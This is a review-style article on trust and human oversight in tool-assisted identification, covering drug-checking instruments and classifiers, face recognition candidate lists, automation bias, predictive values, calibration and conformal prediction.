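# Trust and human oversight in machine-assisted identification of drugs, chemicals and people

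## What are identification tools, and what is well-placed trust in them?

An identification tool is an instrument or computer program that helps someone decide which substance a sample contains, or which person a photograph shows or a fingerprint came from. The tool measures the unknown item, compares the result with measurements of known items (directly, or through a model trained on them) and returns one or more possible answers. Drug-checking services use these tools to tell people what is in the powders and pills they bring in, so that they can reduce the risk of taking them. Police use them on surveillance images and fingerprints from crime scenes. In both settings a person usually makes the final identification, so its quality depends on how accurate the tool is and how well that person judges when to accept its answer.

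### A powder and a face

*Point-of-care community drug checking technologies* (Gozdzialski, Wallace and Hore, 2023) describes four samples from a free service in Victoria, Canada. One was an opioid mixture. The technician, who runs and interprets the instruments, dissolved a little of it in water and dipped two paper test strips into the solution. The strip for fentanyl, a potent synthetic opioid, was positive, and the strip for benzodiazepines, sedatives that make opioids more dangerous, was negative.

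The next test was Fourier-transform infrared spectroscopy (FTIR), which records how strongly a sample absorbs each frequency of infrared light. Every compound has its own absorption pattern, and software can compare an unknown sample's pattern with a reference library of spectra from known substances. The search returned caffeine, with a high match. A second search, after subtracting caffeine from the spectrum, found nothing convincing. Raman spectroscopy, which measures molecular vibrations as FTIR does but uses scattered laser light, also found only caffeine.

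The service then ran the powder through gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC–MS), which separates a mixture in a heated column and identifies each component by the masses of its ions and fragments. Caffeine again dominated the results, alongside one small peak and some ripples in the baseline that an untargeted reading would have missed. The analysts searched for particular fragment masses and found fentanyl, its far more potent relative carfentanil, and etizolam, a benzodiazepine-type sedative to which the strip responds poorly. The earlier misses had ordinary physical causes. Moisture had shifted caffeine's infrared peaks into the region where a trace of fentanyl would show, and fluorescence had degraded the Raman signal.

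*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a similar process for identifying faces. After a camera records a robbery, for example, an investigator submits a frame from the footage, called the probe image, to face recognition software. The software compares it with a large database of mugshots, licence photographs or social media pictures. It then returns a candidate list of possible matches, often with a score for each and any information the system holds about that person's past. An examiner compares the candidates with the probe image and picks one or none.

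For an experiment, Stewart and Kukucka built a list of this kind from a real surveillance image and three look-alikes they found online, to whom they randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. All three were presumably innocent, but 74% of the lay participants named one of them as the robber. A doubtful powder can be tested further with GC–MS, but no equivalent instrument exists for a doubtful face, so confirmation has to come from other evidence, such as an alibi.

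### What the machine returns

A library search returns a ranked list of matches. For another of the Victoria samples, the software scored library entries by their correlation with the unknown spectrum and ranked methamphetamine first. It then subtracted a weighted methamphetamine spectrum, searched the remainder and found dimethylsulfone, a cutting agent barely visible in the original spectrum. The method needs a library entry for every compound present, and it struggles with compounds whose spectra look alike or that are too dilute to absorb much light. A high score for the top match means that the entry resembles the spectrum, but it doesn't indicate what else the powder might contain.

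A trained classifier instead learns from many labelled examples which features go with which label. It gives each new item a score, and a cut-off turns the score into yes or no. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used a neural network that scores photographs of skin lesions from 0 to 100 for melanoma. Beside this score they showed a second one for how closely the photograph resembled the model's training data. In one case the melanoma score was 98 but the similarity score was only 11. A yes alone would not have shown that the model had been trained on few photographs like this one.

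A candidate list comes from searching a database of people. The software ranks the entries by similarity score, a number for how alike two images or prints are, and returns the top few or the top few hundred. If the system always fills the list, it will return candidates even when the right person is not in the database. Stewart and Kukucka borrow a description of such a list as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer", because every face on it is a suspect and no choice can reveal a mistake. A police line-up, by contrast, includes people the police know to be innocent.

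Only some of these tools involve machine learning. The test strips contain antibodies and no software. Library search by correlation is an older matching method that involves no learning, though some drug-checking services add trained models to it. The Victoria group uses regression models to estimate how much fentanyl a sample contains. For one powder, the estimates were 12% from the infrared spectrum and 7% from the Raman spectrum. Current face recognition uses neural networks trained on very large sets of faces. Fingerprint systems were first built on hand-designed methods for comparing minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, and newer systems add trained components. The technique affects how a tool fails, since a trained model can go wrong on unfamiliar input without any outward sign. But a technician with a ranked hit and an examiner with a neural network's candidate both have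 to decide whether to act on an output that is usually good and sometimes wrong.

### Measures of error

If a test flags 80 of 100 samples that contain carfentanil, its sensitivity, the share of samples with the target that it detects, is 80%. If it correctly gives a negative result for 95 of 100 samples without carfentanil, its specificity is 95%. For faces and fingerprints, the usual measure is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly reports as matches. None of these figures alone gives the chance that a particular positive is correct, because that also depends on how common the target is.

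Chemists also call a method "sensitive" if it can find very small amounts. The proper measure of this is the limit of detection, the smallest amount that the method can reliably find. For infrared spectroscopy, the rule of thumb is 5% of the mixture. Gozdzialski and colleagues call this reasonable but say that it often does not hold. The method has detected fentanyl at 1–2% under good conditions, but it detected none in the damp opioid sample. They put the limit for fentanyl strips at about 0.15 micrograms per millilitre of water. With one milligram of powder in each millilitre, that is 0.015% of the powder, more than 300 times lower than the infrared rule of thumb.

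A threshold is the score above which a system reports a match or a detection. Raising it produces fewer false positives and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Paper test strips also have a threshold, which depends partly on the reader's judgment. A visible test line on these strips means a negative result, but the line fades near the limit of detection. Manufacturers tell users to count any line as negative, while some practitioners prefer a category for weak or ambiguous results.

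Strips and infrared scans are presumptive tests, which are quick and give a provisional result. A confirmatory test, such as GC–MS, is more specific and usually works on a different principle. Using a different principle helps because two similar methods can miss the same substance. Infrared and Raman both identified caffeine in the opioid sample, but this was no evidence against carfentanil, because neither could detect it at that concentration.

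### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get them wrong

The terms for how people rely on these tools come from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much) and its disuse (neglecting it). They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which increase when designers choose a threshold without considering how rare the condition is. They used a fourth term, abuse, for when managers and designers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

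Seven years later Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, examined why people misuse and disuse automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output. Intention and circumstances affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it isn't worth the effort. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, however much the operator trusts the machine.

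On this account, reliance is appropriate when it matches what the tool can actually do, and trust best supports appropriate reliance when it matches that capability too. Trust calibration is this match between trust and capability. Overtrust exceeds the tool's capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and can lead to disuse. Lee and See add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so an examiner who is equally sure of the software on a sharp passport photograph and a blurred night-time frame has poor resolution. Specificity, in their sense, is how closely trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system. A technician who trusts the spectrometer to identify cutting agents but doubts its results on traces has suitably specific trust, which a single rating of "trust in the instrument"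 would not capture.

Model calibration is a property of the software alone. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%. A person can still trust a well-calibrated model far too much by treating 80% as certainty, or use a badly calibrated one sensibly after learning to discount its probabilities. This kind of calibration does not apply to a face-search score of 98, which measures resemblance on a scale the vendor chose, not a 98% chance of a match.

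Reviewers of identifications constantly run into a narrower form of misuse, which Skitka and her collaborators call automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on computerised decision aids, divides it into two errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

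Her first experiment put 80 students through simulated flights in which they tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students were warned that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, even though they got fewer than six of the twelve events where the aid failed right and students without it got nearly all of them right. A good average score can therefore hide poor performance on the cases where human oversight is needed.

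The same students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated it and followed it anyway, which is hard to explain if reliance is simply an expression of trust. They were busy, and the aid saved them from checking the gauges. Alberdi et al. (2009) also object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it suggests a single cause and steers organisations towards training and changes of procedure, which do not address all the mechanisms that produce the errors. That seems right, and it is safest to use "reliance" only to describe what people did. Skitka's figures come from undergraduates at a simulator, so they show that both errors happen, but not how often a drug-checking technician or a face examiner commits them.

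Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibrated trust presupposes a knowable right answer against which to judge the tool. They accept the idea for well-defined problems but reject it for open-ended ones, where the goals and options are themselves in doubt. Identification is mostly a well-defined problem. A powder either contains carfentanil or does not, and a laboratory can usually find out. A face also belongs to only one person, though the police may never learn for certain who it is. Deciding what to do with the answer, such as taking less of the drug or making an arrest, is a wider question that even a perfectly trustworthy tool would not settle.

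### What each mistake costs

That wider question depends on the harm each kind of error does, which is almost opposite in the two fields. In drug checking, the worst error is a miss. Someone told that a powder contains caffeine and fentanyl, when it also contains carfentanil, may take a lethal dose. After a false positive, the person may lose the money spent on the drugs and some confidence in the service. In a face search, a false positive is the more serious error because it can put an innocent person in jail. It often involves a miss too, since a wrongful arrest, as Stewart and Kukucka note, leaves the real perpetrator free to harm others.

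Elementary decision theory turns this into a rule. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the target is present, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false positive. Acting on the suspicion is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing an opioid is 99 times as bad as a needless warning, the service should warn at anything above 1%. If arresting an innocent person is ten times as bad as leaving a guilty one at large, the police need more than about 91%. These ratios are only illustrations, and choosing them is a moral judgement that no instrument can make. The threshold also depends on the action being considered, not on the tool. A 30% chance that a candidate is the robber may well justify checking where he was that night, but it is far too low to justify arresting him.

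A single needless warning does little harm, but people stop listening to an alarm that is usually false. Methamphetamine and MDMA can cause a false positive on a fentanyl strip when the solution is too strong, so the Victoria service dissolves those drugs in about 10 millilitres of water instead of two. Its technicians also have to explain that infrared and Raman scans can identify a substance when its pattern is there but cannot rule out a trace. A client who takes "nothing else detected" to mean "nothing else present" makes an omission error.

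## How much should a single machine identification be believed?

The rule for when to act on a suspicion requires *p*, the probability that the target is present. A tool's sensitivity and specificity and the target's prevalence (how common it is among the samples tested) determine the tool's positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are correct.

### From error rates to predictive value

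Write *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *π* for prevalence. Of all samples, a share *π* × *Se* contain the target and test positive, while a share (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*) test positive without containing it. The chance that a positive result is right is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

positive predictive value = *π* × *Se* / [*π* × *Se* + (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

By the same reasoning, the chance that a negative result is wrong is *π* × (1 − *Se*) / [*π* × (1 − *Se*) + (1 − *π*) × *Sp*].

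Gozdzialski, Hutchison and colleagues (2023), in *Toward automated infrared spectral analysis in community drug checking*, tested a classifier for fluorofentanyl, a close chemical relative of fentanyl, on the infrared spectra of 644 opioid samples, 93 of which contained the drug. The classifier detected about 57 of these (61%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 551. So about 57 of its 71 positive results were right (80%), and about 36 of its 573 negative results were wrong (6%).

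Fluorofentanyl was present in 14% of the samples in that test set. If it were present in only 2% and the error rates stayed the same, 200 of every 10,000 samples would contain it. The classifier would detect about 123 of them and raise about 249 false alarms, so only a third of its positive results would be right.

| Prevalence | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are wrong |
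|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 14% (the test set) | 80% | 6% |
| 50% | 96% | 28% |

A positive result from this classifier multiplies the odds that the drug is present by about 24 (61% divided by the false positive rate of 2.5%), and a negative result multiplies them by about 0.4. If the chance that the drug was present was below about 4% before the test, the drug is still more likely absent than present after a positive result. A negative result is weak evidence too. At 14% prevalence, it leaves a 6% chance that the drug is present. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a service should warn about an opioid at any chance above 1%, so it should still warn after this negative result.

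The false positive rate is based on only fourteen false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.2%. At 2% prevalence, that means roughly a quarter to a half of positive results would be correct. Sensitivity also depends on how concentrated the drug is. The median fluorofentanyl content of the training samples was only 2.1% by weight, close to the limit of what infrared can detect, so the classifier would miss more cases if the supply became more dilute.

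Choosing the prevalence also takes judgement. The useful figure is the prevalence among samples like the one being tested, so a city-wide average is the wrong starting point for a powder from a batch that has already caused overdoses. A technician who knows what the client thought they were buying can often estimate the prevalence better than the software can.

### Searching a database

At a false match rate of one in a million, a face recognition search of a database of 10 million faces yields about 10 false matches. Even if the right person is enrolled and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven matches, so each has roughly a 9% chance of being him. If there was only a 50% chance that he was enrolled, that figure drops below 5%.

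The US standards agency NIST models such searches with a binomial formula. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that a search for someone who isn't enrolled returns at least one match. With *N* people in the gallery and a false match rate of *FMR*:

*FPIR* = 1 − (1 − *FMR*)^*N*

In the example above, the chance of at least one false match is 99.995%. The simpler product *N* × *FMR* approximates this chance only when *FMR* is far below 1/*N*. Here it gives 10, which is the expected number of false matches rather than a probability. To keep the chance of any false match to 1% in a gallery of this size, the false match rate would have to be about one in a billion.

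The binomial formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and share one false match rate. The expected count of 10 requires only that one in a million be the right average for this probe against this gallery. Real galleries contain relatives and people of similar age, sex and ancestry, so false matches cluster, with many for one probe and none for another. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms do not search by making *N* separate comparisons. For those, the formula fails and only trial searches can measure the error rate.

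In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used passport-style photographs of 2,091 people to set four commercial algorithms to false match rates between one in 1,000 and one in a million. Those people form about 2.2 million pairs, so only about two pairs would score above the strictest threshold. A rate estimated from so few pairs is rough even for good photographs, and it is little guide to the rate for dark or blurred surveillance frames.

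Many police searches use no effective threshold. NIST describes investigative searches as having a threshold of zero, with higher thresholds for uses that should return only strong matches. A search with a threshold of zero always fills its candidate list, so if the person sought is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, even if the system has a better false match rate.

### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

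WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* reports that police arrested a man for a crime he did not commit after a face search flagged him as a "93% match". The figure is a similarity score, like the 98 in the robbery experiment, not a 93% probability that the identification was correct. The sheriff's office that runs the database told WUWF that its results "are never matches".

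The same score can mean different things in different searches. NIST warns that scores are specific to each algorithm and cannot be compared across algorithms. It also finds that larger databases tend to produce higher scores for the wrong people, because they contain more people who resemble the person being searched for. A score of 93 from a national database is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a small local one.

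Image quality matters even more. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) found the best threshold score for deciding whether a person was in the gallery. It was between 0.46 and 0.52 for clear photographs and between 0.30 and 0.33 for severely degraded ones. A score of 0.40 would therefore count against the person being in the gallery if the photograph was clear, but in favour of it if the photograph was severely degraded.

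Library searches for drugs have the same problem. One sample in the study by Gozdzialski and colleagues was MDMA with 5% MDA, a related stimulant. Its spectrum had a correlation of 0.99 with the most similar spectra from samples containing MDA, and also with the most similar spectra from samples without it. The correlation showed that the powder was mostly MDMA but could not help a technician decide whether it also contained MDA.

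To turn a score into the probability that a match is true, an analyst needs to know how often true matches and false matches reach that score under the same conditions. The analyst also needs the prior odds, the odds that the match is true before the score is considered. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the true-match frequency to the false-match frequency gives the updated odds, which can be converted to a probability.

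### Checking a stated probability

Some tools do report a number labelled as a probability. The drug-checking classifiers above are random forests, which combine many decision trees, and their "probability" is roughly the share of trees that vote for an answer. In examples from Gozdzialski and colleagues, the MDA classifier reported 100% when it correctly found MDA in the MDMA sample, and the fluorofentanyl classifier reported 90% for a correct detection. For another powder, the MDA classifier wrongly reported no MDA, with a probability of 55%.

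None of these cases shows whether the probabilities are well calibrated. When a model assigns a probability of 55%, it should be wrong in 45 cases out of 100, so one error at that level is not evidence of poor calibration. Checking calibration requires comparing the probabilities with the results over many cases, which the main article does not do.

A reliability diagram is the usual way to compare a model's stated probabilities with how often it is right. An analyst sorts a large set of predictions into bins by stated probability (50–60%, 60–70% and so on) and plots the share that were right in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the model is overconfident.

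Expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins. In the first, 600 predictions have an average predicted probability of 95%, and 90% are correct. In the second, 300 have an average of 75%, and 75% are correct. In the third, 100 have an average of 55%, and 45% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 10, or 4 percentage points.

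A low calibration error can still mislead. A model that gave every sample in the fluorofentanyl test set a 14% chance of containing the drug would have almost no calibration error, but it would be useless for telling which samples contained it. A low average can also hide large errors in one bin or on one kind of sample.

A model can also lose its calibration when the samples change. If its "80%" is accurate where 14% of samples contain the drug, it means about 33% where only 2% do, even if samples with and without the drug look the same as before. An analyst who knows the new prevalence can correct for this, but there is no such simple correction when the samples look different from the training data. The powder that the MDA classifier got wrong was 54% MDA, far above any detection limit, and the rest was the cutting agent dimethylsulfone. Gozdzialski and colleagues suggest that this combination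 was too rare in the training data. The most similar reference spectra did indicate MDA, since those from MDA samples correlated at 0.96 with the powder's spectrum and those from samples without MDA at 0.82 to 0.88.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

A classifier trained on forty drugs will, by default, give one of those forty labels to any other drug. Novelty detection is meant to flag such cases. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two versions of the task. Open-set recognition means spotting unknown classes while still classifying the known ones, and out-of-distribution detection means flagging samples that come from a different distribution than the training data. A simple detector flags a sample as novel when the classifier's highest class probability is low, so it misses novel samples to which the classifier assigns a high probability.

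An operator can set a detector to flag, for instance, at most 5% of familiar samples, and that limit will hold as long as later familiar samples resemble the ones used to set it. The operator can't guarantee what share of novel samples the detector will catch, because nobody can calibrate it on a drug that hasn't appeared yet.

In a face search, the unfamiliar case is a person who isn't in the gallery. Pangelinan and colleagues tried to detect such people by running each probe image through ten copies of a face matcher, trained with the same design and data but from different random starting weights. They counted the person as enrolled only if all ten copies ranked the same identity first. They compared this rule with a fixed score threshold set on clear photographs, and with an ideal threshold re-tuned for every condition using the true answers.

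On the most degraded images, the fixed threshold accepted fewer than 2% of the people enrolled in the gallery. The ten-matcher rule accepted 28–46% of them, along with about 2–3% of the people who were not enrolled. The ideal threshold accepted 63–72% of enrolled people, but also 28–38% of those not enrolled. When the ten-matcher rule accepted a search for an enrolled person, it named the right person at least 97% of the time.

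That last figure covers only people who were enrolled, so it is not a predictive value. For the worst images and the gallery with one photograph per person, a match that passed the rule would be right about 91% of the time if half the people searched for were enrolled, and about 60% of the time if only one in ten were.

The rule also shows why agreement between similar tools deserves caution. With clear photographs, all ten matchers agreed on the same wrong person in 6–8% of searches for someone who was not in the gallery. Ten independent guesses among thousands of people would almost never pick the same person, so the matchers must share many of their mistakes. Pangelinan and colleagues used artificially degraded mugshots of Black men and galleries of at most about 13,000 people. They acknowledge that a much larger gallery would give the matchers more chances to agree on one look-alike.

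### Declining to answer

A tool can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person or a laboratory, but this reduces its coverage, the share of cases it answers. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) applied abstention to identifying a molecule from its mass spectrum when no spectrum of that molecule was in the training data. For each spectrum, their model ranked up to 256 candidate molecules with the right chemical formula. Its first choice was correct for only 13% of spectra, though the right molecule was in its top 20 for 48%.

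They then chose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the procedure counts the wrong answers among those accepted in a labelled calibration set. From this it computes an upper limit on the true error rate, then picks the threshold that keeps the most answers without that limit exceeding the tolerable rate. In this study, the chance of exceeding the tolerable rate was at most one in 1,000. For a single threshold fixed in advance, certifying an error rate below 5% with that confidence would require at least 135 accepted answers, even if all were correct.

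The guarantee depends on the calibration cases and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with cards drawn from the same shuffled deck. The guarantee held in the tests, but the tool could not answer for every spectrum. It could answer for up to 87% of spectra when users accepted a 50% chance that the right molecule was missing from the top 20, but for only a small fraction when they required the first choice to be right at stricter error rates.

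The choice of confidence measure mattered a good deal. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ordering of cases and 1 is rejecting them at random, the probability of the top candidate scored 0.37 for first choices. Measures of how far a spectrum lay from the training data scored about 0.98, hardly better than chance. Unfamiliarity and error are evidently different, so a service that wants protection from both may need separate checks. In all of these tests, the true molecule was on the candidate list, which Jürgens and colleagues name as a limitation. The guarantee would not cover a new drug missing from the reference library.

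*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) illustrates what can happen when exchangeability fails. The study used a related method to select molecules, aiming to keep the share of wrong selections to 20%. The actual share was about 17% when the calibration molecules, like the test molecules, had core structures new to the model. It was about 14 percentage points higher when the calibration molecules shared core structures with the training data. The version that met the target required known labels for 428 structurally new molecules. A drug-checking service would similarly need hundreds of laboratory-confirmed samples of unfamiliar kinds.

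### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, set out the standard method. The analyst takes *n* labelled calibration cases and gives each a score for how badly its true label fits the model's output. For a new sample, the analyst tries every possible label *y* in turn, computes the same score and then works out:

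*p*(*y*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as bad) / (*n* + 1)

The set contains every label for which *p*(*y*) is above a chosen level *α*. With 99 calibration cases and *α* = 0.1, a label is included if at least 10 of the 99 cases fitted as badly or worse. If the new sample is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its true label's score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

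The guarantee holds for any underlying model, but *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) points out that a weak model gives large or uninformative sets. The 90% is an average over all samples, so coverage could be 95% for common drugs and 40% for a rare one without breaking the guarantee. Xie and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual kind of input is impossible without stronger assumptions or unlimited data. *Conformal Graph Prediction with Z-Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2026) builds such sets to identify metabolites from mass spectra, again from a finite list of candidates.

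A prediction set cannot include a label missing from the list. Xie and colleagues show that coverage therefore cannot exceed the chance that the new sample's label has appeared before. If half of new samples have new labels, a nominal 90% set contains the true label at most 50% of the time. They add a "joker" label meaning "something not seen before", and decide when to include it using a test related to the Good–Turing estimate, a classical way to predict new species. If 30 of the last 1,000 samples contained a substance that had appeared only once, the next sample has about a 3% chance of containing a new one. On photographs of 2,000 celebrities, sets with the joker met the 80% coverage target, while standard sets fell short when few reference images were available. The joker still relies on exchangeability, so it handles new substances better when they appear at a steady, low rate than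 when the supply changes suddenly.

*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applied conformal sets to the spectra of short-lived astronomical events, including types the classifier did not know. At the 90% level, 77.5% of the unfamiliar spectra received a set with exactly one label, which was necessarily wrong. To an operator, these answers would have looked as definite as correct ones. At the 80% level, 40% of the unfamiliar spectra received an empty set, a useful sign that no known label fitted. But at that level, the true label can also be missing for up to one in five familiar spectra.

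## How do drug-checking services use models to read a sample?

At most drug-checking services, a technician decides what a sample contains, and the software mainly suggests library matches. Researchers, most of them in British Columbia, have trained models that could take over part of this work. How much these models add depends on the information the rest of the visit already provides.

### From the counter to the result

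At Substance, the Victoria drug-checking service, a client brings at least 10 milligrams of a drug, about the size of a grain of rice. Staff explain the limits of the tests and ask a few questions about the drug. The tests take about 20 minutes, though a client may wait an hour or two on a busy day. Elsewhere in the province, more than 24 community organisations offer a quicker version. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* reports that technicians there take about 5 milligrams, run an infrared scan and test strips, and can give a result in five minutes.

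Technicians also use the client's answers as evidence. In British Columbia, they record what the client expected the drug to be and ask whether they have already used any. Since February 2022, according to *Novel adulterants in unregulated opioids and their associations with adverse events*, they have also asked clients who have used it about any ill effects. If a client slept for hours after a normal dose, the technician has reason to look for a sedative. These answers can make an identification more or less likely but can't confirm it, because sellers may mislead clients or not know what they are selling.

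For the infrared scan, the technician presses the powder against a small crystal. In their guide to the instruments, Gozdzialski and colleagues calculate that the light penetrates only about 0.002 millimetres into the powder. The spectrum therefore comes from roughly 10 micrograms, a hundredth of the powder on the crystal. If the powder is badly mixed, the scan can miss fentanyl or overestimate the amount.

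The library search then identifies the main ingredient. Get Your Drugs Tested's *Our drug checking service has some limitations that you need to know* describes reference databases of more than 15,000 substances. The search is poor at detecting small amounts of fentanyl among bulking agents, so trained technicians look for it in parts of the spectrum where caffeine and mannitol absorb little. Subtracting the spectra of known components can reveal others, but this assumes that the spectrum of a mixture is the sum of the spectra of its parts. In practice, molecules in a mixture affect one another and light reaches different depths depending on its wavelength, so what remains after subtraction may be partly an artefact.

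Test strips can detect drugs at concentrations below infrared's limit of roughly 5%. *Contextual factors affecting the implementation of drug checking for harm reduction* reports a comparison by Green and colleagues in which strips detected 96–100% of fentanyl samples and infrared detected 83%. Specificity was 90–98% for strips and 90% for infrared.

Strips vary more than those figures suggest. In *Testing the test strips*, Halifax, Lim and colleagues (2024) tried five manufacturing lots of a widely used fentanyl strip on pure drugs dissolved in water. Two lots from 2017 detected fentanyl at 20 nanograms per millilitre, the manufacturer's stated cut-off, but three lots from 2021 needed 200. For a powder dissolved at 2 milligrams per millilitre, those limits correspond to 0.001% and 0.01% fentanyl. None of the lots detected U-47700, a synthetic opioid outside the fentanyl family, at any concentration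 tested.

False positives also changed between lots. The 2017 lots reacted to MDMA at 50 milligrams per millilitre, far stronger than anyone is likely to test, while the 2021 lots reacted at 2.5 to 5. The 2021 lots also reacted to the anaesthetic lidocaine at 2.5 and to diphenhydramine, an antihistamine that dealers add to opioids, at 0.5 to 1. Some organisations advise diluting methamphetamine and MDMA to 2 milligrams per millilitre. That is only slightly below the level at which the 2021 lots reacted to MDMA, and it would not prevent a false positive from diphenhydramine. Adding more water would prevent one, but would also dilute any fentanyl.

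The scan and the strip can each reveal the other's mistakes. If the scan shows mostly MDMA, a positive strip may be false, and it is worth testing a more dilute solution. A positive strip can also reveal what the scan missed, as it did with the damp opioid sample. Canada's Drug Agency (2026) reviewed 18 accuracy studies in *Drug-Checking Technologies to Detect Compositions of Unregulated Substance Samples* and concluded that services may do best to combine infrared scans, strips and laboratory tests.

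At the end of the visit, the Victoria staff report the main drug, any unexpected drugs, the cutting agents and their approximate proportions, and whether the test strip detected fentanyl. They do not tell clients that a drug is pure or safe, and they warn that they cannot identify a substance missing from their reference database. Get Your Drugs Tested's *Limitations of Our Drug Checking Service* says that the percentages its software gives are estimates based on the ingredients infrared can detect, and do not indicate potency.

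Over nearly six years, harm reduction sites in British Columbia carried out 131,096 checks and sent only 2,032 samples, about one in 65, to a government laboratory, according to *Development and validation of a fentanyl quantification model for drug checking services* (2026). For most clients, then, the result depends on a technician's reading of a spectrum and a test strip, and is not confirmed against a laboratory's own acceptance criteria.

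### Two random forests

A model can be trained on samples that have also been analysed with a more specific instrument. In their classifier study, Gozdzialski and colleagues used 7,091 infrared spectra that the Victoria service recorded between November 2020 and November 2022. The service had also analysed each sample by paper-spray mass spectrometry, in which the operator puts dissolved drug on paper, adds solvent and applies a high voltage to send ions into the mass spectrometer. This method detects drugs at far lower concentrations than infrared does, and the researchers used its results to label each spectrum as containing the target drug or not.

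The researchers chose an easy target, MDA, which usually turns up pure or in high concentration, and a hard one, fluorofentanyl, which dealers cut heavily. For each drug they trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that each use a random part of the data and apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the absorbance at particular frequencies. They then kept only the most influential frequencies, 100 for MDA and 20 for fluorofentanyl. Most of these coincided with strong peaks in the pure drug's spectrum, which suggests that the forests relied partly on the drug's chemistry and not just on quirks of the data.

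For the MDA model, they also chose a slightly less accurate version so that technicians would still recognise the spectra. Converting the spectra to second derivatives, which sharpens overlapping peaks, gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.86. The lighter adjustment they chose gave 0.85.

The MDA forest was trained on 4,963 spectra, of which only 159 came from samples containing the drug. In a separate test set of 2,128, it raised no false alarms among the 2,060 samples without MDA. The paper reports the forest's sensitivity as 79% in the abstract and 81% in the main text. With 68 positive samples in the test, those figures correspond to 54 and 55 detections, a difference of one sample.

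The fluorofentanyl forest was trained on 2,575 opioid samples, 373 of them positive, and had a sensitivity of 61%. Its task was harder than detecting MDA, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for MDA. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen positive sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

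Gozdzialski and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, since nobody knows the full composition of a street drug with certainty. They also note that community drug checking has no formal standard for when a model is good enough to use. For now, each service has to decide for itself whether a model that misses a fifth of MDA samples is worth using.

### Why the forest missed a powder that was half MDA

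One of the missed powders was the mixture of MDA and dimethylsulfone described earlier. The forest gave "no MDA" a probability of 55% and MDA 45%, so a threshold of 40% would have detected the MDA. The researchers used this case to demonstrate two displays meant to help a technician decide whether to accept a model's answer.

The first display uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of MDA without information from either of two peaks, 30% with peak A alone, 20% with peak B alone, and 60% with both. Peak A raises the chance by 20 percentage points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Peak B raises it by 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full rise from 10%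 to 60%.

With 100 inputs, there are too many orderings to try them all, so the software estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It then colours the spectrum red at frequencies that raised the predicted chance of MDA and blue at those that lowered it. The missed powder's spectrum had some red regions, but they weren't enough to produce a positive result.

The second display shows the new spectrum's nearest neighbours in the training data, the two most similar spectra from samples with the drug and the two most similar from samples without it. For the missed powder, the two with MDA were by far the closer matches, and both came from mixtures of MDA and dimethylsulfone, like the powder itself. A technician who saw all four would have had good reason to overrule the forest and look again.

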